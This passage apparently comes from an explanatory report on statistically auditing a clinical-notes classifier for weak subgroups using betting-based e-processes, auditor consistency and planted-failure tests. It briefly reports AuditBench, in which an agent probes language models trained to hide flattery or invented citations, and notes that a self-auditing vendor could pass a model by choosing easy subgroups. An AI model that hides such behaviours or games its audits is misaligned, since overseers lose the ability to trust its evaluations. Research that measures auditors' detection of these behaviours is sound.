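| | From draw m, the auditor tests only failure modes | From draw m, the auditor tests at least one acceptable subgroup |
|---|---|---|
| The model has a failure mode | Auditor's null true; a pass is an error | Both nulls false; neither verdict is an error |
| The model has no failure mode | Impossible | Model's null true; reporting a failure mode is an error |

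The second run above belongs in the top right cell because the hospital's model has a failure mode, but the auditor tested only housing and the model passed. This pass doesn't count as a statistical error, so an auditor who never finds the awkward notes could pass this model almost every time without affecting the 5% error rate. Zhou and colleagues warn that people may mistake such a pass for evidence of robustness. They also prove that if the auditor is certain to settle on failing subgroups whenever any exist, the two nulls become exact opposites as m grows.

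An auditor can find the failure mode and still pass the model. Suppose that from draw m onwards the auditor spends one draw in ten on awkward notes and the rest on housing. The model makes errors on two in five of the awkward notes, but gains on the housing notes outweigh the losses, so the wealth against the auditor's null slowly grows and eventually reaches 20. The fixed bet against the model's null loses money on the housing notes, and its wealth is unlikely to reach 20 first. The auditor could avoid this by betting against the model's null only on the awkward notes.

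The test also doesn't require the auditor to try hard to find a poor-performing subgroup. A vendor auditing its own product could pass by choosing easy subgroups from draw m onwards, so the hospital should make sure that whoever chooses the subgroups wants to find a failure.

### When chance decides which subgroups get tested

The model's null is a fixed statement about the model, but the auditor's null is harder to interpret because the subgroups depend on earlier results, which depend on chance. For example, an auditor might grade 20 random notes, then test only awkward notes if any awkward note in that sample produced an error, and only housing notes otherwise. At least one such error occurs in 33% of audits, so from draw 21 onwards the auditor tests only a failure mode (awkward notes) in those audits and only an acceptable subgroup (housing notes) in the rest.

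If the auditor's null is read as an ordinary hypothesis, it must be true or false before the first draw, and it is true only if the auditor is certain to be testing failure modes from draw m on. This auditor isn't certain to do so, so the null is false. The 5% limit therefore doesn't cover the one-third of audits in which the auditor tests only awkward notes from draw 21 on, although a pass would be most misleading in those audits.

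A guarantee about each run closes this gap. For any model and any auditing strategy,

P(the model passes, and every subgroup tested from draw m until the pass was failing) ≤ α.

The proof uses an imaginary second bettor who copies the auditor's bets from draw m onwards but stops betting for good just before the first draw from an acceptable subgroup. This bettor must know each subgroup's true accuracy, which no real person does. But the proof needs only that the bettor's decisions are fixed before each draw, and they are, because the auditor chooses the subgroup before drawing the note. Every bet the second bettor makes is on a failing subgroup and has an expected multiplier below 1. The second bettor's wealth is therefore a test supermartingale for any model and strategy, and it reaches 20 with probability at most 5%. If the model passes and every subgroup tested since draw m was failing,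 the second bettor never stopped and also holds at least 20. The probability of such a pass is therefore at most 5%.

This limits how often such passes happen among all audits, but not the share of passes among audits in which every tested subgroup was failing. For example, an auditor might test a subgroup with 84% accuracy until the first error and then move permanently to an acceptable one. The auditor stays on the failing subgroup for 27 draws only if all 27 answers are right, which happens in 0.9% of audits. The model passes all of those audits, but 0.9% is still well within the limit.

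The argument also covers passes that include only a few draws from acceptable subgroups. With the 95% guess, each such draw multiplies the wealth by at most 1.118. The second bettor now keeps betting on acceptable subgroups but gives up enough of each payout that the multiplier never exceeds 1. The probability that the model passes with at most j draws from acceptable subgroups since draw m is then at most 0.05 × 1.118^j, which is 8.7% for five draws and 15% for ten. To rule out passes with ten or fewer such draws at the 5% level, an auditor has to raise the threshold from 20 to about 61. Reaching that threshold takes at least 37 right answers in a row.

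### Comparison with clinical trials

Zhou and colleagues say their two thresholds generalise those in clinical trials, where investigators can stop early for efficacy, if a treatment clearly works, or for futility, if it is unlikely to be shown to work. The audit's thresholds concern every sizeable subgroup, instead of the average effect on all patients that a trial measures.

Reaching the audit's second threshold also means more than a futility stop does in a clinical trial. A futility stop usually means that continuing isn't worthwhile, and it doesn't show that the treatment has no effect. An auditor could similarly give up because the wealth against the model's null is too low to recover. With a wealth of 0.0025, the auditor needs 13 errors in a row to reach 20 and may sensibly stop, but the audit would be inconclusive. A pass requires a second e-process to reach 20, with its own limit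 on false rejections.

Trial designers also have to decide whether a futility rule is binding. Brannath and Fischer describe two-stage designs in which investigators stop and accept the null hypothesis if the first p-value is above a preset limit. A stopped trial can't produce a false rejection later, so the designers can make the final test slightly less strict, but only if investigators always follow the rule. According to the notes *ICH Adaptive designs for clinical trials E20*, the international draft guideline on adaptive trials recommends non-binding futility rules, with the Type I error controlled whether or not investigators follow them. The dual test has this property because its threshold for the model's null is 20 regardless of the other test. An auditor can therefore keep looking for failure modes after a pass, and a later rejection of the model's null is still valid.

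Regulators allow much less improvisation than an adaptive audit involves. The draft guideline *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (FDA, 2025) covers only changes that investigators planned before the trial. Under it, investigators should specify in advance the number and timing of interim analyses and the criteria for stopping early for efficacy. According to the guideline, early stopping can also bias the estimated effect, because trials tend to stop when the data look extreme. Passed audits have the same problem. With the 95% guess, the model can pass after 27 right answers out of 27, 37 out of 38, or 47 out of 49, so its observed accuracy in an early pass is at least 95.9%, even if its true accuracy is 92%. The hospital shouldn't quote the observed accuracy as an estimate of the true accuracy.

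### Choosing m

A larger m makes the audit more stringent. If the auditor tests only failure modes from draw 20 onwards, they also do so from draw 40 onwards, so rejecting the null with m = 40 also rules out the null with m = 20. The reverse doesn't hold, because an auditor who needs 30 draws to find the awkward notes might test an acceptable subgroup at draw 25, which would refute the null with m = 20 but not with m = 40.

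Zhou and colleagues recommend a larger m when failures would be dangerous or when the failure mode may be rare, since rarer failures can take more notes to find. An auditor who divides the notes into 20 kinds, each making up 5% of the notes, and grades five of each kind needs 100 notes to try them all. If each kind makes up only 1%, the same search takes 500 notes. With m at 21, the auditor would have tried only four kinds when the second test began.

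They also suggest setting m to the number of cases a typical user would try before trusting the system. A pass would then concern what a user as persistent as the auditor might find. If a machine-learning model is choosing the subgroups, they suggest setting m to the number of examples that type of model usually needs for training. In their simulations, results were similar with m at 10, 40 and 70.

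A larger m delays the earliest possible pass. With the 95% guess, the auditor can't pass the model before draw m + 26, so an auditor who can draw only 40 notes has to set m at 14 or lower. With m = 40, that auditor could still find a failure mode but could never pass the model.

The hospital has to fix m before the audit. If the auditor could choose it afterwards, they could start the count at the beginning of a lucky run. On a subgroup with 84% accuracy, a run of 27 right answers occurs somewhere in 250 draws about 28% of the time, so the model would pass far more often than the 5% limit allows. The auditor can still decide during the audit to end the search and start the second test with the next note. This is valid because the decision uses only past results. The null then concerns the draws after that decision, and the auditor should report when it was made.

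## When passing an audit shows that the model is robust

A pass only shows that the auditor tested at least one acceptable subgroup from draw m onwards. To treat it as evidence that the model has no failure mode, the hospital needs to know that its auditor would have found one if one existed. Zhou and colleagues call an auditor's strategy asymptotically consistent if it always finds an existing failure mode eventually.

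### Consistent auditors

An auditor is consistent if, whenever the model has a failure mode, the accuracies V(S₁), V(S₂), … on the chosen subgroups converge to a limit below q. A consistent auditor of the hospital's model might start with housing or safety and end up testing only awkward notes, in which case the limit is 60%. If the model has no failure mode, a consistent auditor can test anything. The auditor's choices depend on chance, so the convergence must happen with probability 1, although the definition doesn't state this.

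Zhou and colleagues' first theorem is that, with a consistent auditor and a growing budget m, the auditor's null becomes true exactly when the model has a failure mode. Raising m can turn the auditor's null from false to true but never back. In the limit, the null is that there is some draw, however late, after which the auditor tests only failure modes. The proof has two halves:

- If the limiting null is true, the auditor tests a failure mode at some point, so the model has one. This half doesn't need a consistent auditor.
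- If the model has a failure mode, V(S_t) converges to some limit L below q. From some draw onwards, every V(S_t) is closer to L than q is, and so is below q. The limiting null is therefore true.

The proof requires only that the accuracies eventually stay below q. If an auditor alternates forever between subgroups with 60% and 70% accuracy, the accuracies have no limit, but the theorem's conclusion still holds.

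### Why the theorem gives no error rate

The theorem doesn't specify how large m has to be. An auditor could grade a million housing notes before grading any others and still be consistent. When m is 21, the hospital's model would pass at least 95% of this auditor's audits, because it is 95% accurate on housing notes.

Even for a sensible auditor, no value of m works for every model, because rarer failures take longer to find and milder ones take longer to recognise. Showing that a subgroup's accuracy is 84% rather than 85% takes about 7,800 notes, even with a correct guess. Letting m grow without limit doesn't help in practice, because the auditor can't pass any model before draw m.

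### Strategies that might qualify

Zhou and colleagues suggest three kinds of strategy. The simplest is to grade random inputs and train a second model to predict v(x), the probability of a right answer on each input. Suppose these predictions are off by η on average across the population. If the auditor tests the ε share of inputs with the lowest predictions, then

accuracy on the chosen share ≤ lowest possible accuracy + η/ε.

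The chosen share can differ from the truly worst share only because of prediction errors. Those errors add up to at most η across the population, so the average performance of the two shares, each of size ε, can differ by at most η/ε. In the hospital example, the worst subgroup is 25 percentage points below q, so the predicted-worst 5% is sure to be a failure mode once η is below 0.05 × 25, or 1.25 points. A less accurate predictor may also succeed if it ranks the awkward notes lowest.

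With a suitable predictor, η shrinks towards zero as the random sample grows. But an auditor who only samples at random isn't consistent, because they always test the whole population, on which the hospital's model has 90.4% accuracy. The auditor eventually has to start testing the share of the population on which the model is predicted to perform worst.

The second kind of strategy is active learning, in which the auditor grades the inputs that are likely to improve the predictor most. It usually needs fewer grades, but the auditor still has to make the same switch.

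The third comes from research on bandits, named after slot machines. A gambler faces several machines with unknown payouts and must divide plays between the one that looks best and others that might be better. For an auditor, the machines are subgroups and a wrong answer is a payout. The upper confidence bound rule chooses the machine whose payout could plausibly be highest, given the results so far. In an audit, this means choosing the subgroup whose accuracy could plausibly be lowest, which may be because the model did badly on it or because the auditor has hardly tested it.

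### How Zhou and colleagues' auditor searches

The automated auditor in Zhou and colleagues' experiments combines these ideas.

1. It grades a few random inputs, 2 in the main simulations and 20 in the audit of the clinical-notes pipeline.
2. It converts each input into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar content. For the clinical pipeline, the text is the definition of a category followed by the note.
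3. It trains a group of small neural networks to predict from the embedding whether the audited model will be right. Each network has one hidden layer of 5 or 10 units.
4. It finds the ε share of inputs with the lowest predicted accuracy. If the prediction for this share is below q, it draws the next input from there.
5. Otherwise it explores, drawing from the half of the inputs with the lowest plausible accuracy.
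6. After each grade, it retrains the networks and returns to step 4.

The auditor also adjusts the networks' size and training time after every grade, favouring the settings that have recently given the best predictions. An audit took about 15 minutes on two processor cores.

According to an appendix, the auditor explores on 5% of draws, whatever it predicts. This protects it from mistakes such as a confident but wrong prediction that the awkward notes are fine. However, the protection is slow. If the exploratory draws are random, only one draw in 400 is both exploratory and an awkward note, and the main simulations stop after 250 draws.

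### The exploration gap

The same 5% prevents the auditor from being consistent. Each exploratory draw comes from the whole population, which is an acceptable subgroup, and the auditor makes one every 20 draws on average. The chance of making none in the next k draws is 0.95^k, which shrinks to zero as k grows. However large m is, the auditor will therefore test an acceptable subgroup later, so the auditor's null is false even though the model has a failure mode. Exploring only the worst-looking half of the notes doesn't solve this, because that half is also acceptable. Even with a perfect ranking, the hospital's model is 88.8% accurate on it.

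The auditor could explore less and less often. If the probability of exploring at draw t is 1/t, the expected number of exploratory draws grows without limit, and the auditor never stops returning to acceptable subgroups. If the probability is 1/t², the expected total is 1.64, so the auditor eventually stops exploring, but may do so before finding the failure mode.

Zhou and colleagues also argue that regret bounds from bandit research imply consistency. Regret is the total lost by not always choosing the best option, which in an audit is the sum of the differences between V(S_t) and the lowest possible accuracy. Low regret limits how often the auditor tests acceptable subgroups, but the auditor may keep returning to them indefinitely. For example, it might test housing on draws 1, 4, 9, 16 and every later square number, and awkward notes on all the others. After 10,000 draws it has tested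 housing only 100 times, and its average regret per draw tends to zero, but it never stops testing housing.

In *Sequential Test for the Lowest Mean*, Kaufmann, Koolen and Garivier (2018) study almost the same problem for a fixed list of groups, which is to decide with few samples whether the lowest of several averages is below a threshold. They consider Thompson sampling, which picks a random plausible average for each group, given the results so far, and samples the group with the lowest pick. If it runs forever, the share of samples from the worst group tends to 1. That limit still allows occasional samples from other groups, so it doesn't make an auditor consistent.

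The best way to sample depends on whether any group is below the threshold. If so, nearly all draws should go to the worst group. If not, the draws should be spread over all groups, with more going to those near the threshold. Kaufmann and colleagues show that Thompson sampling suits only the first case, while choosing the group with the lowest plausible average suits only the second. Their own method, Murphy sampling, works like Thompson sampling but always assumes that at least one group is below the threshold. In both cases, the share of draws it gives each group converges to the best share.

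#### Why exploration does little harm to the test

Occasional exploration breaks the theorem but barely affects the e-process. Suppose the auditor has found the awkward notes, and before each draw it decides at random whether to take one of them (95% of the time) or explore the whole population (5%). If its bet doesn't depend on this decision, the next answer is right with probability

0.95 × 60% + 0.05 × 90.4% = 61.5%.

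This is well below 85%, so a bet on a right answer is still unfavourable, and the 5% limit on passing still applies. The same is true for any failing subgroup with accuracy below about 84.7%.

This also suggests repairing the theorem by counting the whole mixture as the chosen subgroup. Li and colleagues' definition allows this because a subpopulation can include fractions of groups of inputs. No note is more than 19.05 times as common in the mixture as in the population, which is within the limit of 20 times for a subpopulation with a prevalence of 5%. An auditor who defines subgroups this way can explore forever and still be consistent, unless the failure is so mild that exploration raises the model's performance on the mixture to q or above.

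Alternatively, the auditor can mark some draws as exploratory in advance and bet nothing on them in the second test. The auditor's null hypothesis then covers only the other draws.

### An error rate for a finite audit

A hospital with a limited budget needs to know how likely the auditor is to have settled on a failure mode by draw m. Suppose that, whenever the model has a failure mode, the auditor fails with probability at most β to be testing one at every draw from m until the audit ends. If the model has a failure mode, it can pass in two ways:

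- It passes while every subgroup tested since draw m was failing. By the guarantee about each run, this has probability at most α.
- It passes after the auditor has tested an acceptable subgroup since draw m. This has probability at most β.

Therefore

P(the model passes although it has a failure mode) ≤ α + β.

If the model has no failure mode, calling it robust is correct, so the probability of wrongly declaring a model robust is at most α + β for any model.

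With α at 5% and β at 10%, the limit is 15%. To bring it down to 5%, the hospital could use an auditor with β at 3% and set α at 2%. The wealth would then have to reach 50 instead of 20, which takes 36 right answers in a row instead of 27. With β at 40%, the limit stays above 40% however small α is, so improving the auditor would help far more than setting a stricter threshold.

β also depends on how the auditor counts exploratory draws. An auditor who explores on 5% of draws has a 75% chance of exploring at least once in 27 draws. If exploratory draws count as acceptable subgroups, β is about 75% or more and the limit is useless. If the auditor counts the mixture as the subgroup, exploration doesn't add to β in this way.

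The α + β limit can be higher than the actual chance that a fragile model passes, because an auditor who strays from a failure mode won't necessarily pass the model. The chance that a model is fragile given that it passed is a different quantity, which also depends on how common fragile models are. Suppose 90% of robust models pass and 15% of fragile ones do. If 20 of 100 models are fragile, 3 of the 75 that pass will be fragile (4%). If 80 are fragile, 12 of the 30 that pass will be fragile (40%).

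### Measuring β with planted failures

One way to estimate β is to plant weaknesses in models and see whether the auditor finds them. In *EvalTree*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain that measuring how completely a method finds a model's weaknesses requires already knowing all of them, which we don't for real models. They instead choose ten weaknesses for each benchmark and generate artificial grades that are lower on the matching questions. The hospital could do the same with its notes, without paying a clinician to grade any.

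In a planted test, the evaluator knows the true accuracy of every subgroup and can record the last draw on which the auditor tested an acceptable subgroup. The estimate of β is the share of audits in which that draw is m or later. These records also help the hospital choose m. If all 59 of 59 auditors have settled on a failure mode by draw 40 and stay there, then with 95% confidence β is at most 5% for m = 40. Showing at the same confidence that β is at most 10% takes 29 successes in 29 audits. The evaluator can also estimate the probability of a wrong declaration directly, without β, by counting how often models with planted failures pass.

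These estimates apply only to failures like the planted ones. For example, an auditor that uses embeddings may easily find a failure confined to one school subject, since texts on the same subject have similar embeddings. It may be much less likely to find a failure on notes that mention two conditions in an unusual order. The evaluator should therefore plant failures of several kinds, sizes and severities, and report the worst result as well as the average.

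The evaluator also has to check that the planted failures exist. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) describes dcbench, a public collection of 886 test settings for image classifiers with labelled weak subgroups. The paper found that the classifier did better on a number of these subgroups than it did overall.

Regret bounds could limit β without any experiments, but they are too loose for small audits. A standard bound for the upper confidence bound rule allows an average of roughly 8 ln(n)/Δ² draws from each group other than the worst, where n is the total number of draws and Δ is the difference in accuracy between that group and the worst one. The hospital's model is 32 percentage points less accurate on awkward notes than on ordinary ones, so for an audit of 250 draws the bound allows about 430 draws from the ordinary notes, more than the whole audit.

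### How well existing auditors find planted failures

Published tests don't measure β exactly, but they suggest that it can be large. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga et al., 2026) compared six automated methods for finding weak subgroups in image data. Each dataset had two known weak subgroups, such as land birds photographed over water. The paper matched each of these to the most similar group that a method had found, then counted how many of that group's ten most typical images belonged to the weak subgroup.

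| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA (faces) | MetaShift (cats and dogs) | MNIST-Sum (digits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CB-SLICE | 78% | 92% | 82% | 95% |
| Domino | 72% | 63% | 70% | 44% |
| GEORGE | 22% | 49% | 83% | 17% |
| HiBug2 | 20% | 55% | 60% | 50% |
| K-means | 11% | 17% | 21% | 5% |
| Spotlight | 5% | 0% | 20% | 5% |

These figures are for one type of classifier, and the ranking of the methods varies between datasets. GEORGE is as good as any method on cats and dogs but poor on birds. The researchers used the known answer to pick the discovered group that matched best, whereas an auditor would have to decide which of the groups to test.

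A group's most typical members can also make it look like a better match for the weak subgroup than it is. On the bird images, 72% of Domino's ten most typical images belonged to the weak subgroup, but only 17% of the whole matched group did. If the hospital's auditor tested a group with 17% awkward notes and 83% ordinary ones, the model's accuracy on it would be 86.6%, which is acceptable, so the model could pass even though the auditor had in a sense found the failure mode.

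People have trouble interpreting such groups too. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) asked 15 people to look at groups of images that an object detector had often got wrong and describe where it was weak. The researchers then tested the descriptions on new images. People were right more often with groups from two discovery algorithms than with random errors, but they weren't always right. Different people often described the same group differently. A description that fitted more of the images in a group was no more likely to be correct, so an auditor should test a description before trusting it, even if it seems to explain the group well.

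In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested an AI agent on 56 language models they had trained to hide an unwanted behaviour, such as flattering users or inventing citations. The agent questioned each model, then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, and counted as successful if any guess was right. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat access and in 58.0% with the best additional tool. With that tool, it succeeded in 86.6% of runs on models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions. On the hardest type of model, the average success rate across tools was 22.2%.

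These failure rates aren't estimates of β, because the agent had to name a behaviour rather than choose a subgroup with low accuracy. The agent also ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that newer ones now outperform, so current agents may do better. But Sheshadri and colleagues point out that planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that arise naturally. The wide variation between types of model is another reason not to rely on a single kind of planted failure.

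There is less evidence on human auditors, because people can't retake a test once they have learned the answer. In an earlier exercise that Sheshadri and colleagues describe, three of four teams found a hidden objective in a language model. With so few teams, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 75%.

Another flaw in the model can also keep an auditor from reporting the first. In *Measurement Boundaries in LLM Financial Agent Evaluation* (2026), AI auditors checked records of trading agents for a planted rule violation. Adding a second defect reduced one auditor's reporting rate for the original violation from 93% to 30%, and another's from 78% to 32%. In a subgroup audit, finding either of two failure modes is enough, so missing one would often do no harm. But a conspicuous weakness on 1% of notes could distract the auditor from a failure mode on 5%.

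*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) warns that an auditor's detection rate can't be applied to another setting without its false-positive rate, decision rule and task description, partly because an auditor can catch more faults by flagging more. An auditor that tests one subgroup per draw can't raise its success rate by flagging more, but its β still depends on q, ε, m and the kind of input. The hospital should therefore measure β on its own notes with the settings it plans to use.

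Unless the auditor's quality has been measured, a pass can give false reassurance. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) survey red-teaming, in which people or programs try to make an AI system misbehave. They conclude that red-teaming can be valuable, but that presenting it as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater". Zhou and colleagues cite this warning when they discuss weak auditors, but leave measuring auditor quality to future work.

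### The difficulty of searching many subgroups

Some failures are hard to find even for an auditor with plenty of graded data. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, give the example of a population divided evenly by race and by sex, and a classifier that accepts only Black men and white women. It accepts half of each race and half of each sex, so it looks fair on each attribute separately, but it rejects every Black woman. An auditor has to check combinations of attributes to find this, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of attributes. If subgroups are defined by requiring, excluding or ignoring each of 30 yes-or-no attributes, there are 3³⁰ of them, or about 200 trillion.

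Kearns and colleagues prove that finding an unfairly treated subgroup is essentially as hard as weak agnostic learning, a standard machine learning problem. In that problem, a program must find a rule that predicts labels slightly better than guessing, whenever some rule in a given collection does clearly better. The problems are linked because a subgroup that the classifier accepts unusually often is also a rule that helps predict the classifier's decisions. The same reasoning applies to an accuracy audit if right and wrong answers replace acceptances and rejections.

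Computer scientists have strong reasons to think this learning problem is hard in the worst case. Under standard assumptions, in some populations no algorithm can reliably find the unfair subgroups in a reasonable time, even if subgroups are just combinations of yes-or-no attributes. This doesn't rule out consistent auditors, since they can take as long as they like. But for rich collections of subgroups, probably no auditor can be both consistent and fast for every model.

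The prevalence threshold can make the search much easier. If the 30 attributes are independent and each is present in half of the notes, a combination of five has a prevalence of 3.1%. With ε at 5%, the auditor needs to consider only the roughly 470,000 combinations of at most four attributes, which a computer can check quickly once it has enough grades. The threshold reduces the search less when nearly all notes share some attributes, because long combinations of those attributes can still be common.

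Practical methods can also succeed on problems that are hopeless in the worst case. Kearns and colleagues used simple regression to search for unfair subgroups in a real dataset on communities and crime. A subgroup could be any set defined by a weighted sum of 18 attributes. The regression worked well enough to help them train classifiers with similar false-positive rates across these subgroups. But a method that finds subgroups in one dataset may still miss them in another, so this success doesn't bound β for the hospital's notes.

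## Certifying every subgroup directly and what it costs

Measuring an auditor's failure rate β takes a lot of work, and the result holds only for failures like the planted ones. The hospital could try to avoid measuring β by instead testing the hypothesis that at least one sizeable subgroup has an accuracy below 85%. Rejecting this hypothesis would show that the model has no failure mode, regardless of who chose the notes. This is practical for a short list of named groups, though it usually takes several hundred notes. Covering all possible subgroups works only if the model is almost perfect.

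### One bet for each named group

Suppose the hospital sorts its notes into nine groups. (Zhou and colleagues sort science questions into nine groups in some of their simulations, by three subjects and three education levels.) The null hypothesis is that accuracy is below 85% in at least one group.

The auditor keeps a separate wealth for each of the nine groups, starting at 1, and bets on right answers using the usual guess that the model is right 95% of the time. An answer on a housing note changes only the housing wealth. The evidence against the null hypothesis is the smallest of the nine wealths.

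This minimum is an e-process. Suppose the null is true because accuracy on substance-use notes is below 85%. Each bet on a substance-use note then has an expected multiplier below 1, and notes from other groups don't change the substance-use wealth. That wealth is therefore a test supermartingale, however the auditor chooses the next group. The minimum can never exceed it, so the expected value of the minimum at any stopping time is at most 1. The same argument works for any failing group, so the auditor doesn't need to know which one fails. By Ville's inequality, the chance that all nine wealths are ever 20 or more at the same time is at most 5%.

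The auditor can also stop betting on a group once its wealth reaches 20, and use the remaining notes to test the other groups. The survey *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) describes the same kind of test for choosing a model's settings after training. An e-process for each setting tests the hypothesis that the setting's risk is above a target, and rejecting that hypothesis certifies that the setting is acceptable.

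The nine tests don't need the usual Bonferroni correction, which would raise the threshold from 20 to 180, because the auditor can wrongly clear the model only if the wealth of a failing group reaches 20. If several groups fail, all of their wealths have to reach 20, which is even less likely. *Anytime-Valid Model Evaluation with Selective Queries* (2026) uses similar reasoning to find the best few models in a larger collection. It runs one e-process against each possible set of winners, and it can return a wrong set only by eliminating the right one. Choosing the best three of ten models involves 120 possible sets, but the threshold stays at 1/α.

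The auditor does need a correction to publish a list of the groups that passed. If all nine groups were failing, each could have up to a 5% chance of being listed, and the chance of listing at least one could be as high as 37%. With the corrected threshold of 180, each group needs 47 right answers in a row instead of 27.

Multiplying the nine wealths together would be a serious mistake, because good results in eight groups could hide bad results in the ninth. Suppose eight groups each produce 27 right answers, and the ninth produces 12 errors in 30 notes. The ninth wealth is then about 0.00001, but the product of all nine is about 380,000.

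The auditor can combine groups in this way when testing the model's null, because that hypothesis makes every bet on an error fair or unfavourable. *Multi-Armed Sequential Hypothesis Testing by Betting* (2026) studies hypotheses of this kind, which apply to every data source at once, and proves that choosing the next source adaptively preserves the error guarantee. The hypothesis that some group fails, however, makes only that group's bets unfavourable.

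Clearing nine separate groups also clears all 511 combinations of them, because the accuracy on a combination is a weighted average of the accuracies on its parts. But it doesn't cover subgroups that cut across the groups. If awkward notes make up 5% of every group, the hospital's model has 90.4% accuracy on each of the nine. An auditor with enough notes could correctly clear every group even though the model is right on only 60% of the awkward notes.

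### The cost of clearing nine groups

With the 95% guess, each group needs at least 27 right answers, so clearing all nine groups takes at least 243 notes, even with no errors. A model with 95% accuracy on every group has about a four-in-a-million chance of getting all 243 right. It usually makes some errors, and each group then takes about 59 notes, or roughly 530 in total.

A cleverer test could save only a little. Kaufmann and colleagues give a lower bound on the average number of draws for any test that decides whether the lowest of several averages is below a threshold. It uses the quantity

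d(μ, q) = μ ln(μ/q) + (1 − μ) ln((1 − μ)/(1 − q)),

which is also how fast the logarithm of the wealth grows, on average, when a bettor correctly guesses that the accuracy is μ. Write μ_a for the accuracy on group a and μ* for the lowest of these accuracies. The characteristic time T* is

- 1/d(μ*, q) if μ* is below q
- the sum of 1/d(μ_a, q) over all groups if μ* is above q.

If the test may be wrong at most 5% of the time in either direction, it needs on average at least 0.9 × ln 19 = 2.65 times T* draws. For a group with 55% accuracy, d is 0.255, so the bound is 2.65/0.255, or about 10 draws. For nine groups with 95% accuracy, d is 0.0507 for each, so the bound is 9 × 2.65/0.0507, or about 470 draws.

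| True accuracies | Minimum average number of draws |
|---|---|
| Lowest group at 55% | 10 |
| Lowest group at 75% | 78 |
| Lowest group at 80% | 293 |
| All nine groups at 98% | 240 |
| All nine groups at 95% | 470 |
| All nine groups at 92% | 1,060 |
| All nine groups at 90% | 2,190 |

The two formulas follow from what would make each conclusion wrong. The conclusion that all nine groups are acceptable would be wrong if even one were below 85%. The auditor has to rule this out for each group separately, so the draws needed for each group add up. The conclusion that some group is failing would be wrong only if every group were acceptable. Strong evidence against a single group rules this out, so the best plan is to take every draw from the worst group.

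A single borderline group can account for most of the draws needed to certify a model. If eight groups have 95% accuracy and the ninth has 86%, the bound is about 7,000 draws, 6,600 of them from the ninth group.

The figure of 10 draws for exposing a failing group is optimistic because it assumes the auditor already knows which group to test. Kaufmann and colleagues prove a second bound, for tests that treat all groups alike, that includes some draws from every group. It adds to the required number of draws only if the allowed error rate is below 1/(2K³), where K is the number of groups. For nine groups this threshold is about 0.07%, so the second bound adds nothing at the 5% level, although in practice searching for the failing group still takes extra draws.

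### When a group is too small

Some named groups are too small to clear. Suppose the hospital has only 15 notes from patients on a rare treatment and regards them as a random sample of future ones. Even if the model answers all 15 correctly, the 95% guess raises the wealth only to 5.3. No other bet would be enough, because a model with just under 85% accuracy would get all 15 right almost 9% of the time.

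*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) calls this kind of barrier a resolution limit. The paper tests whether a classifier gives a demographic group favourable decisions at the same rate as everyone else. If 90% of the population receives an unfavourable decision, the test cannot detect that the classifier disadvantages a group with fewer than 35 members, even if every member receives one. The method uses a large-sample test for big groups and a Bayesian test for small ones. Both apply to a sample that the auditor has already collected.

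A group that is too small doesn't count as a violation in a fairness test, but it prevents the model from being cleared in the hospital's test. The hospital then has to collect more notes, merge the group with a similar one or disclose that the certificate leaves it out.

### Murphy sampling

Kaufmann and colleagues named Murphy sampling, their method that suits both cases, after Murphy's law. Before each draw, the auditor does the following:

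1. For each group, work out which accuracies are plausible given the grades so far (a Bayesian posterior distribution).
2. Pick one plausible accuracy at random for each group.
3. If none of the picks is below q, throw them all away and pick again.
4. Test the group with the lowest pick.

Thompson sampling is the same without step 3. Suppose there are only two groups, and the model has answered all 20 housing notes and all 5 safety notes correctly. If the auditor started with all accuracies equally plausible, Thompson sampling would test safety next with probability 78%. Murphy sampling would do so with probability 94%, because a failure is much more plausible in the group with only five notes.

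If no group fails, this keeps moving draws towards the group the auditor could most easily be wrong about. After many draws, the chance of imagining a failure is about the same for every group. For group a, that chance shrinks roughly like e^(−N_a × d(μ_a, q)), where N_a is the number of notes from the group. The chances stay about equal only if N_a is proportional to 1/d(μ_a, q), which is the division of draws given by the lower bound. A group with 90% accuracy receives almost five times as many draws as one with 95%.

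If a group fails, nearly every set of picks soon includes an accuracy below q. Step 3 then rarely changes anything, and the method concentrates on the worst group, as Thompson sampling does.

Kaufmann and colleagues tested the method on simulated groups with normally distributed scores. With five acceptable groups, Murphy sampling needed about as many draws as the best rule for that case, which always tests the group whose accuracy could plausibly be lowest. Thompson sampling did far worse. With ten groups, some failing, Murphy sampling needed fewer draws than the rule that was best with five.

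As with the e-processes, their stopping rules need a correction for the number of groups only when declaring that some group fails, not when declaring every group acceptable, because any of the groups could cause a false alarm of failure. The rules never gave a wrong answer in their simulations, which suggests that they stopped later than the allowed error rate required.

The hospital can instead use Murphy sampling with the betting tests. Murphy sampling chooses groups based only on past grades, so both the e-process against the model's null and the minimum of the nine wealths stay valid. The hospital can then use the e-process to stop the audit early if a group fails, or the minimum wealth to clear the groups if none does.

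### Every possible subgroup

There are infinitely many possible subgroups, so nobody can run a separate bet on each one. But the hospital can cover them all at once by showing that the model makes very few errors overall.

The reason is that a subgroup can't contain more errors than the whole population. If the overall error rate is e, then for any subgroup S with prevalence at least ε,

error rate on S ≤ e/μ(S) ≤ e/ε.

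If e is at most ε(1 − q), the error rate on S is at most 1 − q, so its accuracy is at least q. With the hospital's thresholds, ε(1 − q) is 0.05 × 0.15 = 0.75%. A model with at least 99.25% overall accuracy therefore has no failure mode, however its errors are distributed. An earlier calculation showed that a model that always gives the same answer to the same note satisfies the model's null only if its error rate is this low. The inequality shows that an error rate this low is sufficient for any model.

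The auditor can test this on random notes from the whole population, without searching for weak subgroups. If the overall error rate were just above 0.75%, the chance of 398 right answers in a row would be at most 5%, so 398 random notes without an error certify every subgroup. In betting terms, the auditor is betting that the model is perfect, and a single error loses all the money. If the auditor instead bets that the model is right 99.9% of the time, the test can survive an error, but one error raises the number of right answers needed from 459 to 768.

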